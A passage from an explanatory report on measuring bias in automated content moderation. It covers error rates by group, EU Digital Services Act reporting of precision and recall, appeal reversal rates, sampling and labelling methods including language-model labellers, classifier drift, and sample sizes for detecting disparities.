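| Abusive posts | 4,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Abusive posts removed | 3,200 | 800 | 800 |
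| Harmless posts removed | 480 | 495 | 2,880 |
| All posts removed | 3,680 | 1,295 | 3,680 |
| Recall | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 0.5% | 2.9% |

The platform removes almost three times as many posts from group A as from group B, which would look like bias if an audit only counted removals, but its error rates are the same for both groups. The same audit would miss a serious disparity between groups A and C. The platform removes equal numbers of posts from each, but a harmless post from group C is nearly six times as likely to be removed as one from group A.

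In *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*, Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) followed 9,000 politically active Twitter users, half of whom had shared a pro-Trump hashtag in October 2020 and half a pro-Biden one. By July 2021, Twitter had suspended 19.6% of the pro-Trump group and 4.5% of the pro-Biden group. But the pro-Trump group had also shared far more links to low-quality news sites, even when only Republicans rated the sites' quality. In simulations, a politically neutral policy of suspending people who shared such links would still have suspended more conservatives than liberals.

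The study, which concerns misinformation, shows that a gap of more than four to one can arise without political bias. It doesn't establish why Twitter suspended these accounts or that it treated both sides fairly, since a neutral policy could still be badly enforced. The same caution applies to the Instagram research that NBC reported. Given what other studies have found about African American English, a system that disables Black users' accounts 50% more often may well be making more mistakes about them, but the 50% figure alone can't confirm it.

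### What further data would

To distinguish classifier errors from differences in behaviour between groups, an investigator needs a labelled sample of each group's posts, including posts that the platform left alone. The labellers should know the language and the rules, but not the platform's decision or, where possible, which side the author is on. Such a sample is difficult to draw when abuse is rare.

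Auditors also need the platform's logs, because they record which system restricted a post or account and at what threshold. In the No Kings case, the logs would show whether the coalition's account had triggered a general activity limit and how often similarly active accounts avoided it. Appeals are a poorer substitute because they cover only people who noticed the penalty and contested it, and they exclude abuse that the platform missed.

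Some of this should already exist for Brazil. Meta listed 17 measures for the court, including a promise that a person would review any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts within two hours. Those reviews should show what share of the restrictions on each campaign was wrong. To calculate a false positive rate, the court would also need to know how much harmless activity by each campaign the same systems had checked and not restricted.

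## Error rates that platforms are required to publish

Platforms rarely volunteer the data that would settle such disputes, but the European Union now requires them to publish some of it. Article 15 of its *Digital Services Act* (DSA, 2022) requires all but the smallest online services to report on their automated moderation, including "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Article 42 requires very large platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to report every six months and give these indicators for each of the EU's 24 official languages.

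Very large platforms must also assess, at least once a year, the risks that their services, including their moderation systems, pose to fundamental rights such as non-discrimination (Article 34). They must reduce those risks (Article 35) and pay for an independent audit every year (Article 37). Regulators can demand data, and approved researchers can request it to study the risks (Article 40). If a platform discovered that it was wrongly removing one minority's posts more often than other people's, it would have to treat this as a risk, but Articles 15 and 42 wouldn't require it to publish the difference in error rates.

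### From "accuracy" to precision and recall

The Act doesn't define "accuracy". Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) pointed out that literal accuracy is unsuitable when violations are rare, and that the law doesn't specify which data or correct answers to measure it against.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) fixed the first problem by introducing standard templates that require figures for accuracy, precision and recall. The Commission adopted it on 4 November 2024, and the templates apply to data from 1 July 2025. Very large platforms therefore had to publish their first standardised reports, covering the second half of 2025, by the end of February 2026. Smaller services' first full standardised reports will cover 2026.

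The second problem remains, because each platform chooses its own test data and describes its method in a text field. The instructions also ask for all three measures "for automatically removed content", which makes little sense for recall. A platform that tests only posts it removed has no missed violations to count, so its recall is always 100% and its accuracy is the same as its precision.

Under the instructions, companies should describe, "where possible", how their error figures vary between groups, "such as demographic categories". This is the closest the reporting rules come to requiring error rates by group, and a company can easily say that the comparison wasn't possible.

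### The first standardised figures

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examined the first reports from eight large platforms. Only Facebook and Instagram gave error figures for all 24 languages. X covered seven and LinkedIn 22, although the paper elsewhere says LinkedIn reported by country. Snapchat, TikTok and YouTube reported by country, and Pinterest provided neither breakdown. Snapchat said it doesn't generally track the language of content. Country is a poor substitute for language because some countries have several official languages. Belgium, for example, has three.

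The table shows each platform's overall figures. The last column is a calculation from the other three, assuming that they describe the same set of test items:

Share of items that break the rules = (1 − accuracy) / [(1 − recall) + recall × (1 − precision) / precision]

The top line shows errors per item tested. The bottom line shows errors, both misses and wrongful flags, per item that breaks the rules.

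| | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Implied share of test items that break the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100% | 96% | 52% | under 1% |
| Instagram | 100% | 97% | 73% | under 2% |
| LinkedIn | 99% | 98% | 87% | about 7% |
| Pinterest | 92% | 96% | 93% | about 74% |
| Snapchat | 84% | 94% | 95% | impossible |
| TikTok | 91.8% | 97.6% | 93.8% | about 96% |
| X | 98.8% | 99.8% | 98.7% | about 75% |
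| YouTube (excluding ads) | 98.9% | 86.4% | 0.15% | about 1% |

Facebook's automated systems missed nearly half of the violations in the test, yet their accuracy rounds to 100% because violations were so rare.

Ranking the platforms by precision would be a mistake, because they can't all have used the same kind of test. Facebook's figures are consistent with a test on a sample of ordinary posts, while TikTok's are consistent with a test on content that almost all broke the rules. Precision is bound to be high in a test like TikTok's, because there is so little harmless content to flag by mistake. TikTok's figures are consistent with its systems having flagged around 60% of the few harmless items, although rounding makes that number very uncertain.

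Snapchat's figures for recall, precision and accuracy can't all describe the same set of decisions. If 1,000 items break the rules, a system with 95% recall catches 950 and misses 50. At 94% precision, it also wrongly flags about 61 harmless items. Its accuracy would then be at least 950 out of 1,061, or about 90%, because any harmless items it correctly left alone would raise the figure. Snapchat may have averaged results from different systems or countries.

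Taken literally, YouTube's recall means that its automated systems missed more than 998 of every 1,000 violations. YouTube reported a recall of nearly 100% for ads, so it may have defined recall differently for the two kinds of content.

### Confirmed by whom?

Platforms can calculate an error rate by having people check a sample of decisions, or by counting the decisions they reversed after users complained. They don't always make clear which method they used. According to Social Media Today, TikTok described 97.6% of its automated decisions as "confirmed as correct", which could mean that reviewers checked a sample or that the decisions weren't reversed on appeal.

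Meta's global precision figures, which come from a labelled sample, are about 91% for Facebook and 92% for Instagram. Its EU reports give 96% and 97%, which imply error rates less than half as high. The two sets of figures aren't directly comparable, because the global ones cover a later period and may include decisions by people.

The figures from appeals are much higher. Under the DSA, users can complain to the platform free of charge and then take the dispute to an outside body. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms overturned around 30% of the 165 million decisions that users contested in the Act's first two years. Maynard calculates in *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* that very large services overturned 39.1% of contested decisions in the second half of 2025. The rate was 46.2% at TikTok, 11.8% at Snapchat and 9.6% at YouTube.

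Maynard calls the reversal rate the closest thing in the DSA to a self-graded error rate. But it covers only decisions that someone contested, and Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, points out that some groups are much more likely to appeal than others. Here are two invented groups for which a platform makes exactly the same share of mistakes and judges every appeal correctly:

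| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Posts removed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Posts wrongly removed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Actual share of removals that were mistakes | 10% | 10% |
| Appeals over wrongly removed posts | 400 | 100 |
| Appeals over correctly removed posts | 1,200 | 100 |
| Removals reversed | 400 | 100 |
| Reversals as a share of removals | 4% | 1% |
| Reversals as a share of appeals | 25% | 50% |

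The platform appears to make four times as many mistakes about group A as about group B if it publishes reversals as a share of removals, but half as many if it publishes them as a share of appeals. Neither difference is real, and either rate could just as easily hide a real difference between the groups.

People may choose not to appeal because they can't read the form, they don't expect to win, or they fear a penalty. The DSA allows platforms to suspend people who repeatedly make unfounded complaints, and Maynard counted about 1.5 million such suspensions by YouTube in six months.

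Appeals can still reveal inconsistencies in published figures. TikTok reported taking about 259 million actions on its own initiative for breaches of its terms in the second half of 2025. At a precision of 97.6%, about 6 million would have been mistakes, but TikTok reversed about 7 million decisions after complaints. The 97.6% is too high if both counts cover the same decisions, but they may not, because complaints can also concern decisions by people and refusals to remove reported posts.

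Cases that reach an outside body are even less typical, because few users persist that far. Appeals Centre Europe (2026), one of these bodies, received more than 24,000 disputes in the year to March 2026. It disagreed with the platform in 59% of the cases where it could review the content, but this figure is not an estimate of the error rate across all moderation decisions.

### What the reports leave out

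The largest gap in the published error rates is missed abuse. Recall is supposed to measure it, but an accurate figure requires the platform to label a random sample of the posts it left up. X trains its abuse model on violations it has already detected. If it tests the model on similar material, its recall of 98.7% excludes any kind of abuse that X has never noticed. The Appeals Centre's report describes platforms as systematically failing to enforce their own hate speech policies, according to Davies (2026), but disputes can't show what share of hate speech the platforms miss.

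The language breakdown also leaves out many languages people in the EU speak. Arabic and Hebrew aren't official EU languages, so the disparity BSR found in Meta's enforcement would not appear in these reports.

A single figure for a language can hide a classifier's poor performance on a dialect. Suppose a platform removes 100,000 posts in one language, of which 5,000 are in a minority dialect. If 30% of the removals in the dialect and 3% of the others are mistakes, overall precision is still almost 96%, the same as Facebook's reported figure.

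The templates don't record which groups authors belong to, and they record little about which groups are targeted. INACH, a network of organisations that work against online hate, complained that earlier reports didn't break down illegal hate speech by protected characteristic. The new templates have separate categories for abuse of women, including incitement to hatred, but put hate speech against other groups into one general category. Even for abuse of women, the templates give a count of removals, which doesn't show how much abuse the platform missed.

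### Checks by auditors and researchers

Transparency reports have a reputation as public relations. Zornetta (2026) considers the Article 37 audits one of the DSA's most significant answers to disclosures that nobody can verify. So far the audits have done little to verify error rates. Davy concludes that the first audit reports don't really address how to measure whether moderation works. EY's second audit of Google's services covered the year to May 2025, before the new templates applied, so it couldn't test the figures in the table.

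Trujillo and colleagues also tested the reports by comparing them with a public database to which platforms must submit a record of each moderation decision. They found substantial inconsistencies for all eight platforms. LinkedIn reported taking 4 million actions on its own initiative for breaches of its terms, but the database contained only 150,000. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive automated moderation, yet marked none of their database records as fully automated. Such discrepancies matter because a platform can't calculate the error rate of its automated decisions without knowing which decisions were automated.

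The database can't fill the gaps in the reports. The eight platforms submitted 630 million records in six months, but the records contain only metadata and don't identify the post, so outsiders can't read a removed post and judge whether the decision was right. Article 40 is more promising because approved researchers could use it to request labelled samples or the error measurements that platforms use internally. That access is now available, but Davy expects results to take some time.

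### Proposals for fuller disclosure and the objections

The main proposal dates back to at least 2019, when independent experts commissioned by Facebook urged it to publish precision and recall for both automated and human decisions. They also warned against using appeal reversals as the only public measure of accuracy. Facebook replied that ambiguous cases would complicate such measures, although Davy notes that the company already used them internally. Meta began publishing global precision in 2025, but its headline figures still don't include recall.

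Davy argues that regulators could make more progress by expecting very large platforms to include these measures in their annual risk assessments whenever they claim their moderation is effective. This wouldn't require a change in the law. Meta's claim that its language models make 13% fewer mistakes than reviewers would be an obvious place to start.

Writing for EFF, York and McSherry (2026) argue in *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay* that accountability must keep pace with automation. EFF wants regular bias audits, which would have to go beyond the DSA's templates because those don't require platforms to report separate results for any community.

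Platforms have some reasonable objections, including privacy. *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes* reports, for example, that YouTube said the Appeals Centre lacked the safeguards YouTube needed to share user data. Privacy is a serious obstacle to publishing error rates by author group, because a platform would have to collect or guess its users' race or religion. It is a much weaker objection to publishing them by target group, since reviewers can usually see from a post whom it attacks.

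Fuller disclosure could also help people evade detection if it included thresholds or examples of missed posts, but a recall figure for Polish or for attacks on disabled people would help them very little.

The amount of labelling required is a better argument, at least for recall. If 1% of posts are abusive, finding 500 abusive posts by random sampling means labelling about 50,000 posts, or 1.2 million across 24 languages. Precision takes far less labelling to measure because reviewers need to check only posts that the platform has already removed. Sampling 1,000 removals in each language would require 24,000 labels, which is few for companies that handle millions of complaints every six months.

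## Sampling and labelling live decisions

With continuous evaluation, a platform can measure its own error rates every week or even every day, rather than waiting for a six-monthly report.

### The evaluation cycle

One round of continuous evaluation has seven steps:

1. Log every decision. The record should contain the post, its score, the threshold, the action taken, and the version of the model and of the rules. The platform has to save the post itself, because the original may disappear.
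2. Sample both flagged and unflagged posts, and record each post's chance of selection.
3. Label the sample under the current rules. Labellers shouldn't see the score or the decision, because people tend to go along with an answer that is already on the screen. They also bring biases of their own, as the studies of annotators found.
4. Assign each post to a group, according to who wrote it, whom it attacks or whom it mentions.
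5. Calculate the false positive rate and the false negative rate for each group.
6. Compare the rates between groups and with a baseline, such as the same group's rates before the last model update. A statistical test then has to show whether the difference is more than chance.
7. Investigate. The first check is to label the same posts again, in case the labels caused the change. After that, the evaluator can look for a word, a rule or a model version that the errors have in common.

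The most detailed public account of such a system is *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026), which describes a process that Pinterest has run daily for over a year. Each run stores the sampled posts, their chances of selection, the labels, and the versions of the policy, the labelling model and its prompt. When a weekly figure moves by more than a set amount, the system alerts a member of staff. The team then relabels the same posts and sends those that most influence the estimate to experts before accepting the change as real.

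### Why missed abuse is hard to measure

On the hypothetical platform described earlier, group B writes 10,000 posts and the classifier flags 387 of them, 90 abusive and 297 harmless. Labelling all 387 takes little work and is almost enough to determine the false positive rate. An evaluator who assumed that every unflagged post was harmless would calculate 297/9,910, which still rounds to the correct 3%.

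The false negative rate is much harder. The 9,613 unflagged posts contain only 10 abusive ones, so a random sample of 1,000 finds about one on average, and each find stands for 9.6 posts. The true recall is 90%, but the evaluator could get any of these results:

| Abusive posts found | Chance of this result | Estimated number missed | Estimated recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 39% | 10 | 90% |
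| 2 | 20% | 19 | 82% |
| 3 or more | 8% | 29 or more | 76% or less |

In one round out of three, the evaluator would conclude that the classifier had caught everything.

### Sampling more heavily where misses are likely

Suppose that 8 of the 10 missed posts are among the 500 that scored just below the threshold. The evaluator can split the unflagged posts into these 500 and the other 9,113, then use the same 1,000 labels on all of the first group and a random 500 from the second. This method, called stratified sampling, is certain to find those 8 posts in this example.

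The sample no longer resembles the unflagged posts as a whole. Treating 8 finds in 1,000 as a rate of 0.8% would therefore give a wrong estimate of 77 missed posts and a recall of 54%. Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by counting each find as 1 divided by its chance of selection. Posts just below the threshold were certain to be in the sample, so each abusive one counts once. Each of the other posts had a chance of 500/9,113, so an abusive one counts as 9,113/500, or about 18, to account for abusive posts that weren't sampled.

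Estimated number missed = 8 + 18.2 × (abusive posts found among the other 500)

In about nine rounds out of ten, the evaluator finds no abusive posts among the other 500 and estimates 8 misses, for a recall of 92%. In most of the remaining rounds the evaluator finds one, which raises the estimate to 26 and lowers the apparent recall to 77%. Over many rounds the estimates average 10, the correct number, with a standard deviation of about 6 posts, compared with 9 for the simple random sample. Pooling several rounds is a better remedy than discarding the single find as an outlier, because discarding it would mean that the two abusive posts with low scores never count.

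The method helps only if evaluators know roughly where the misses are. If the classifier gives a group's new slang a score near zero, all the abuse that uses it will be in the large set. Evaluators can also sample more heavily from posts that users reported or that a second model scored highly. Meta's *Prevalence* (2025) describes using context in this way. For example, if people saw violations more often in Groups than in Feed, the company would sample more views from Groups.

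Pinterest's system applies the same idea without dividing posts into sets. Each post's chance of selection is roughly proportional to:

views × (risk score^γ + ε)

The small constant ε gives even the lowest-scoring posts some chance of being sampled, and γ controls how strongly the sample favours risky posts. Pinterest uses γ = 1, which in three policy areas produced 6 to 11 times as many violating posts as sampling by views alone. In a simulation by Dobi and colleagues, raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the range of uncertainty by 46%. At γ = 4, a fifth of the sampled posts were violations, but the range was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1 because a few posts with very large weights dominated the result.

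They also simulated a risk model that had gone badly out of date. The estimates stayed correct on average, but their range of uncertainty grew by 63%. The same should apply to a biased risk model. If it gives low scores to abuse aimed at one group, the weights will keep that group's estimate correct on average, but the estimate will be less precise than those for other groups.

### Prevalence is not an error rate

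Most sampling that platforms describe publicly measures the prevalence of violating content, usually as a share of views instead of posts. Meta labels a sample of views on Facebook and Instagram to estimate the percentage that showed violating content. YouTube has a similar measure, the Violative View Rate, and Google commissioned the consultancy Analysis Group to review the sampling behind it.

These figures show how much abuse people saw, but they don't give the classifier's recall. Prevalence can be low because the system catches nearly all abuse or because there is little to catch. To calculate recall, the evaluator also needs to know how much abuse the system stopped.

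Counting views also gives little weight to abuse that few people see. If only the target reads a threat, it counts once, while a widely viewed insult may count a million times. Meta's measure leaves out private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. A global average can also hide a small group's experience.

Pinterest can break down a single daily sample by country, part of the app and age of the content. The same design would work for demographic groups if the platform could identify them and also sampled the posts it removed.

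Evaluators can get such breakdowns with fewer labels by using classifier scores. *Uncertainty Estimation For Community Standards Violation In Online Social Networks* (2020) and *Surrogate-Based Prevalence Measurement for Large-Scale A/B Testing* (Xu and O'Sullivan, 2026) both use a small labelled sample to learn what share of posts at each score break the rules, then apply that curve to the scores of all the unlabelled posts. A single curve assumes that posts with the same score are equally likely to break the rules whichever group they come from, which is what a bias audit is meant to test. If the classifier scores group B's harmless posts too high, a curve based mainly on group A will count many of them as abuse. Each group therefore needs its own curve, fitted to its own labelled sample.

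### Working out who belongs to which group

Platforms seldom know their users' race, religion or sexuality, so evaluators have to identify groups in other ways.

| Method | What it identifies | Main errors | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers record whom a post attacks | Target group | Coded references and unclear targets | Low |
| List of identity terms | Posts that mention a group | Misses nicknames and slang, and says nothing about the author | Low |
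| Language detection | Posts in a language | Struggles with short or mixed-language posts, and merges dialects | Low |
| Dialect model | Posts that resemble a dialect | Misses members who don't write in it, and includes outsiders who do | Moderate, because the score can act as a guess about race |
| Names and locations | Author's probable race or ethnicity | Needs real names and addresses, and its errors vary by neighbourhood | High, because the platform makes a guess about each person |
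| Voluntary survey | Author's own description | People who answer may differ from those who don't | High, but with consent |

Labellers can record which group a post targets as they read it, but the author's group is harder to determine. In the United States, where lenders are not allowed to collect applicants' race for most loans other than mortgages, auditors often use Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). It uses census figures on surnames and neighbourhoods to estimate the probability that a person belongs to each racial group. *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination* (2019) reports that BISG outperforms older methods but still gives biased estimates of disparity, and proposes reporting the full range of disparities consistent with the data. BISG is poorly suited to social media, where many people use invented names and most live outside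 the United States.

Mistakes in assigning groups can make a disparity look smaller or larger. On the hypothetical platform, the true false positive rates are 1% for group A and 3% for group B. Suppose a method puts a fifth of B's posts in group A and a twentieth of A's posts in group B. If these mistakes are unrelated to the classifier's errors, the measured rates are about 1.05% and 2.3%, so the ratio falls from 3 to 2.2.

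A dialect model's mistakes are unlikely to be independent of the abuse classifier's, because both models may respond to the same words. Suppose half of group B's harmless posts are in a dialect, and the classifier flags 5% of those but only 1% of the rest. It then flags 3% of B's harmless posts overall. An evaluator who identifies B by its dialect will measure 5%, which is correct for posts in the dialect but overstates the risk to the group as a whole.

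It is probably best to use a low-effort method for every round and check it against an occasional voluntary survey. The platform can keep the survey answers separate from people's accounts and give evaluators only the totals for each group. Even then, a leaked list of gay or Muslim users could put people in danger in some countries.

### What changes after launch

*No Time Like the Present* (Justen, Müller and Niemann, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of drift. In "real" drift, the same comment would now get a different label, for example because the rules changed. In "virtual" drift, the incoming comments change but the standard for labelling them stays the same.

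Words can change meaning. "Gammon", for example, meant ham before it became a British political insult. Events can also change what people talk about and whom they attack. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) cites research showing that some terms aimed at Asian communities became more offensive during the Covid-19 pandemic. On Facebook, violent and graphic content rose from about 0.15% of views to about 0.20% in the first half of 2026, which Meta attributes to real-world events.

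Labellers' judgements can also drift. The measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in late 2025, and Meta attributed the apparent increase to changes in how it trained reviewers and organised their work. An evaluator who saw one group's error rate rise by half during such changes could easily blame the classifier for a shift in labelling.

*Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes ways to tell these causes apart. Pinterest keeps a set of posts that experts have labelled. When a policy changes, the experts relabel the set so that, before testing a model against the new policy, Pinterest knows how many answers should change. Pinterest also runs two regular checks on the language model that labels its samples. It tests the model on the newest posts in the set, where a fall in quality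 suggests that content has changed. It also repeats an old test with the same posts, model and prompt, where any significant change in the results points to a technical fault. The same checks would work for an abuse classifier if the set contained enough posts for each group.

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) notes that a drop in a classifier's accuracy from 95% to 80% goes unnoticed until someone checks its decisions against labels. Software can monitor the text or the scores for changes in the meantime, but *DriftGuard* (2026) warns that abuse aimed at a particular identity can increase while the overall mix of text hardly changes. The paper proposes monitoring such categories separately.

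### How fast classifiers decay

Not all earlier studies found sharp drops in performance on newer data, although *HALTT* (2026), a study of how hateful vocabulary changes over a century, says they consistently did.

In *Examining Temporal Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, Jin, Mu and colleagues (2023) trained neural networks on five datasets, using both random and chronological splits. A random split mixes old and new posts in both training and testing. With a chronological split, the networks train on the oldest posts and are tested on the newest, which is closer to what happens after launch.

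| Dataset | Period covered | F1, random split | F1, chronological split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, English | 33 months | 83.3 | 66.3 |
| Sanguinetti, Italian | 26 months | 74.9 | 65.1 |
| Pereira, Spanish | 10 months | 73.4 | 72.7 |
| Founta, English | 10 days | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| Jiang, Chinese | 8 years | 77.5 | 76.8 |

Scores generally fell further over longer periods, but the score on the Chinese dataset, which covers eight years, fell by less than a point. Jin and colleagues suggest this may be because the dataset covers only sexism, and so fewer topics. The largest drop, on the Waseem and Hovy dataset, may not be due to time alone. A handful of accounts wrote most of the abuse in it, so a random split lets a classifier recognise authors from its training data in the test, and a chronological split may partly remove that advantage. The later tweets don't seem to have been harder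 in themselves, since a language model not trained on the dataset scored 71.5 on them and 64.3 on the random selection.

Justen and colleagues had better data for this purpose, about 256,000 comments submitted to a German newspaper between November 2018 and June 2020, including the 6.6% that moderators rejected. They trained a classifier on the first year and tested it on each later month. Its F1 fell from 0.66 in November 2019 to 0.47 in June 2020, dropping sharply as the pandemic began and words such as "corona" and "lockdown" became common in the comments.

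Old training data explains only part of this decline. A second classifier, trained partly on comments from the test months, also declined, from 0.69 to 0.57, about two thirds of the first classifier's fall. The later comments may have been harder to judge, or the moderators may have become less consistent. But only a third of the second classifier's training comments came from the test months, so it was partly out of date too.

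Language models might be expected to last longer because they learn from far more text. Di Bonaventura and colleagues tested 20 models on Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and concluded that most became worse at detecting hateful posts. Their main example is a model called mT0-large. The published scores don't support that conclusion for this model, because the mix of posts changed. The scores imply that about half of the 2017 posts were hateful, but only about 30% of the 2022 posts. F1 for hateful posts falls when they become rarer, even if the model's error rates stay the same. Working back from the scores gives these approximate rates:

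| | 2017 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| mT0-large: F1 for hateful posts | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| mT0-large: implied recall | 48% | 48% |
| mT0-large: implied false positive rate | 43% | 44% |
| GPT-4o: F1 for hateful posts | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o: implied recall | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4o: implied false positive rate | 30% | 36% |

Neither model became worse at catching hate. GPT-4o may have become slightly more likely to flag harmless posts, but the 2017 figures appear to come from only about 120 posts. An evaluator who tracked F1 for each group could make the same mistake whenever the amount of abuse changed, so it is better to track the two error rates instead.

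The second experiment in *Hatevolution* is better evidence that new vocabulary matters. Di Bonaventura and colleagues took 341 sentences and replaced one word in each with a recent coinage that kept the meaning. GPT-4o classified the two sentences differently in 9.4% of the pairs, and six of the 20 models did so in more than 10%. These models are now old, and newer ones will recognise more of those words, but they will also encounter words coined after their training.

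These studies show that error rates can change within months, but none reports whether the change is larger for some groups than for others.

### The feedback loop

Many platforms send only flagged posts to reviewers, and those reviews supply the labels for the next model. Suppose 1,000 posts contain a slang word common in group B, and 50 of them are abusive. The classifier flags 100 of the posts, including 40 of the abusive ones. Reviewers therefore see a sample in which 40% of the posts containing the word are abusive, compared with 5% of all posts containing it. If the platform adds those 100 posts to training data drawn mostly from ordinary traffic, the next model can learn to treat the word as strong evidence of abuse. It will then flag more harmless posts that contain the word, and reviewers will see those too.

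This can happen even if the reviewers make no mistakes. Their correct labels on 60 harmless posts help, but nobody labels the 890 harmless posts that the classifier left alone. Nobody labels the 10 abusive posts it missed either, so the next model learns nothing from them. Twitter's abuse model had a similar problem, because Twitter trained it partly on tweets that an earlier version had scored highly.

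The remedy is to keep labelling some randomly chosen posts, whatever their score. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI did this when choosing examples from its live traffic to train an early moderation model. The company combined a random sample with texts that the current model scored above a threshold and texts that it scored close to 0.5, where it was least certain.

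Random sampling alone would have been very inefficient. Only 3.4% of randomly chosen texts had any undesired content, compared with about 40% of those the combined method selected. The figures were 0.17% and 3.09% for hateful content, and 0.03% and 0.67% for threatening hate. Finding 100 examples of threatening hate at random would have taken more than 300,000 labels.

OpenAI also audited its labellers. For each category, auditors checked 10 texts that labellers had marked as undesired and 10 that the model had scored above 50%. Markov and colleagues use the second set to estimate how much the labellers missed. That set leaves out any text that the model scored low, so the labellers, the model and the audit could all miss an unfamiliar slur.

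The purpose was to train a better model, and the paper doesn't report error rates by group. It does report that the model could give higher hate scores to text containing "gay" and higher sexual scores to text containing "her", and that attempts to fix this had not fully worked. OpenAI has since replaced that model.

### Language models as labellers

Labelling costs are the main obstacle to frequent evaluation. Dobi and colleagues report that using a language model instead of human reviewers cut Pinterest's labelling costs more than tenfold. The company now labels between 10,000 and 100,000 posts a day in typical policy areas, enough to detect changes of 5% to 6.5% from one week to the next. For a group that supplies a tenth of the sample, the smallest detectable change would be about three times as large.

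A model that labels well on a balanced test may still be unfit to count rare abuse. If r is the labeller's recall, f its false positive rate and θ the true prevalence, then:

Measured prevalence = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

When θ is tiny, the second term can be much larger than the first. Suppose a language model labels all 9,613 of group B's unflagged posts. It correctly labels 9 of the 10 abusive posts and wrongly labels 1% of the harmless ones, or 96 posts, as abusive. The classifier then seems to have missed 105 abusive posts, and its recall appears to be 46% when it is 90%.

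If the evaluator knows r and f, solving the equation for θ removes the error:

θ = (measured prevalence − f) / (r − f)

An audit of bias needs separate values for each group, because earlier studies found that language models label some groups' posts, and posts about some groups, less accurately than others. A single average would make the labeller's bias look like bias in the classifier. Measuring small values of f also requires people to check many posts. If f is 0.1%, they would have to check 1,000 harmless posts from a group to expect even one mistake.

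Pinterest's tests show how much the choice of model matters. Tian and colleagues compared labellers on adult content and concluded that language models were about as good as a single non-expert reviewer. The F1 scores support this, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, with one prompt, scored within half a point of the reviewer. But its false positive rate was 47.7 percentage points higher than the reviewer's, which would make it useless for counting rare violations.

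Newer models did much better in the later tests by Dobi and colleagues. The table gives differences from a single human reviewer, in percentage points, for one unnamed policy area.

| Labeller | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of three human reviewers | +3.3 | −1.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | −8.0 | −2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −14.0 | −2.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +4.0 | +3.3 |
| Majority of three language model labels | −5.0 | −2.7 |

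Two of the three models had fewer false positives than the reviewer but missed more violations. Pinterest chose its prompts to favour fewer false positives, for the reason shown in the equation. The company keeps the actual error rates confidential and reports none by group, so the table doesn't show whether any of these labellers would be accurate enough for an audit of hate speech.

The labeller should also differ from the classifier under test, or their shared mistakes will count as correct decisions. Pinterest keeps the two separate. Meta has begun using AI to help measure prevalence and is also moving enforcement to language models, but it has not said whether it uses different models for the two jobs.

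An evaluator can use a language model only to choose which posts people label, without trusting the model's own labels. In group B's case, people would check all 105 posts that the model marked as abusive and find the 9 that really are. They would also check a random 500 of the 9,508 posts it marked as harmless, and count each abusive post in that sample as 19. This takes 605 human labels instead of 1,000, and the estimate is more precise than the one from sampling near the threshold. The estimate is also correct on average even if the model is biased against group B, because people supply every label used in the calculation.

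## Statistical tests for a disparity in a stream of decisions

Measured error rates vary by chance, so an evaluator needs a rule for deciding when a difference between groups is real. The rule has to keep working as new labels arrive.

### How many labels a single test needs

The usual approach is to choose a sample size, label that many posts and run one test. The significance level, α, is the chance of a false alarm when the true rates are equal, and most researchers set it at 5%. Power is the chance of detecting a real difference of a given size, and the usual target is 80%. If the groups' true false positive rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of labelled harmless posts needed from each group is approximately:

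n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The same formula works for false negative rates if n counts abusive posts.

| Difference to detect | Labelled posts needed per group |
|---|---|
| False positive rates of 1% and 3% | about 770 harmless posts |
| False positive rates of 1.0% and 1.2% | about 43,000 harmless posts |
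| False negative rates of 10% and 20% | about 200 abusive posts |

Small gaps take large samples to detect because the formula divides by the square of the gap. At a prevalence of 1%, getting even the small sample in the last row means labelling about 20,000 random posts from each group.

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, point out that guidance on sample sizes has neglected groups of unequal size. Labelling more posts from the larger group helps only up to a point. Even an evaluator who knew group A's false positive rate exactly would need about 570 harmless posts from group B to tell a rate of 1% from one of 3%.

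Audits with too few posts can miss very large gaps. *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?* tested a classifier for TikTok videos that wrongly flagged 2 of 12 harmless clips in no identifiable language and 4 of 46 harmless clips in English. The gap was 8 percentage points, but with so few clips, a test would detect a true gap of that size only about 11% of the time. The test would reach 80% power only if the false positive rate for clips in no identifiable language were 45% to 50%.

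### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

Suppose an evaluator tests each week's new labels at the 5% level. If the classifier treats the groups equally, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 93%. Testing all the labels collected so far each week lowers that chance, but it is still about 32% after 50 checks. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) notes that an evaluator who keeps checking this way is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

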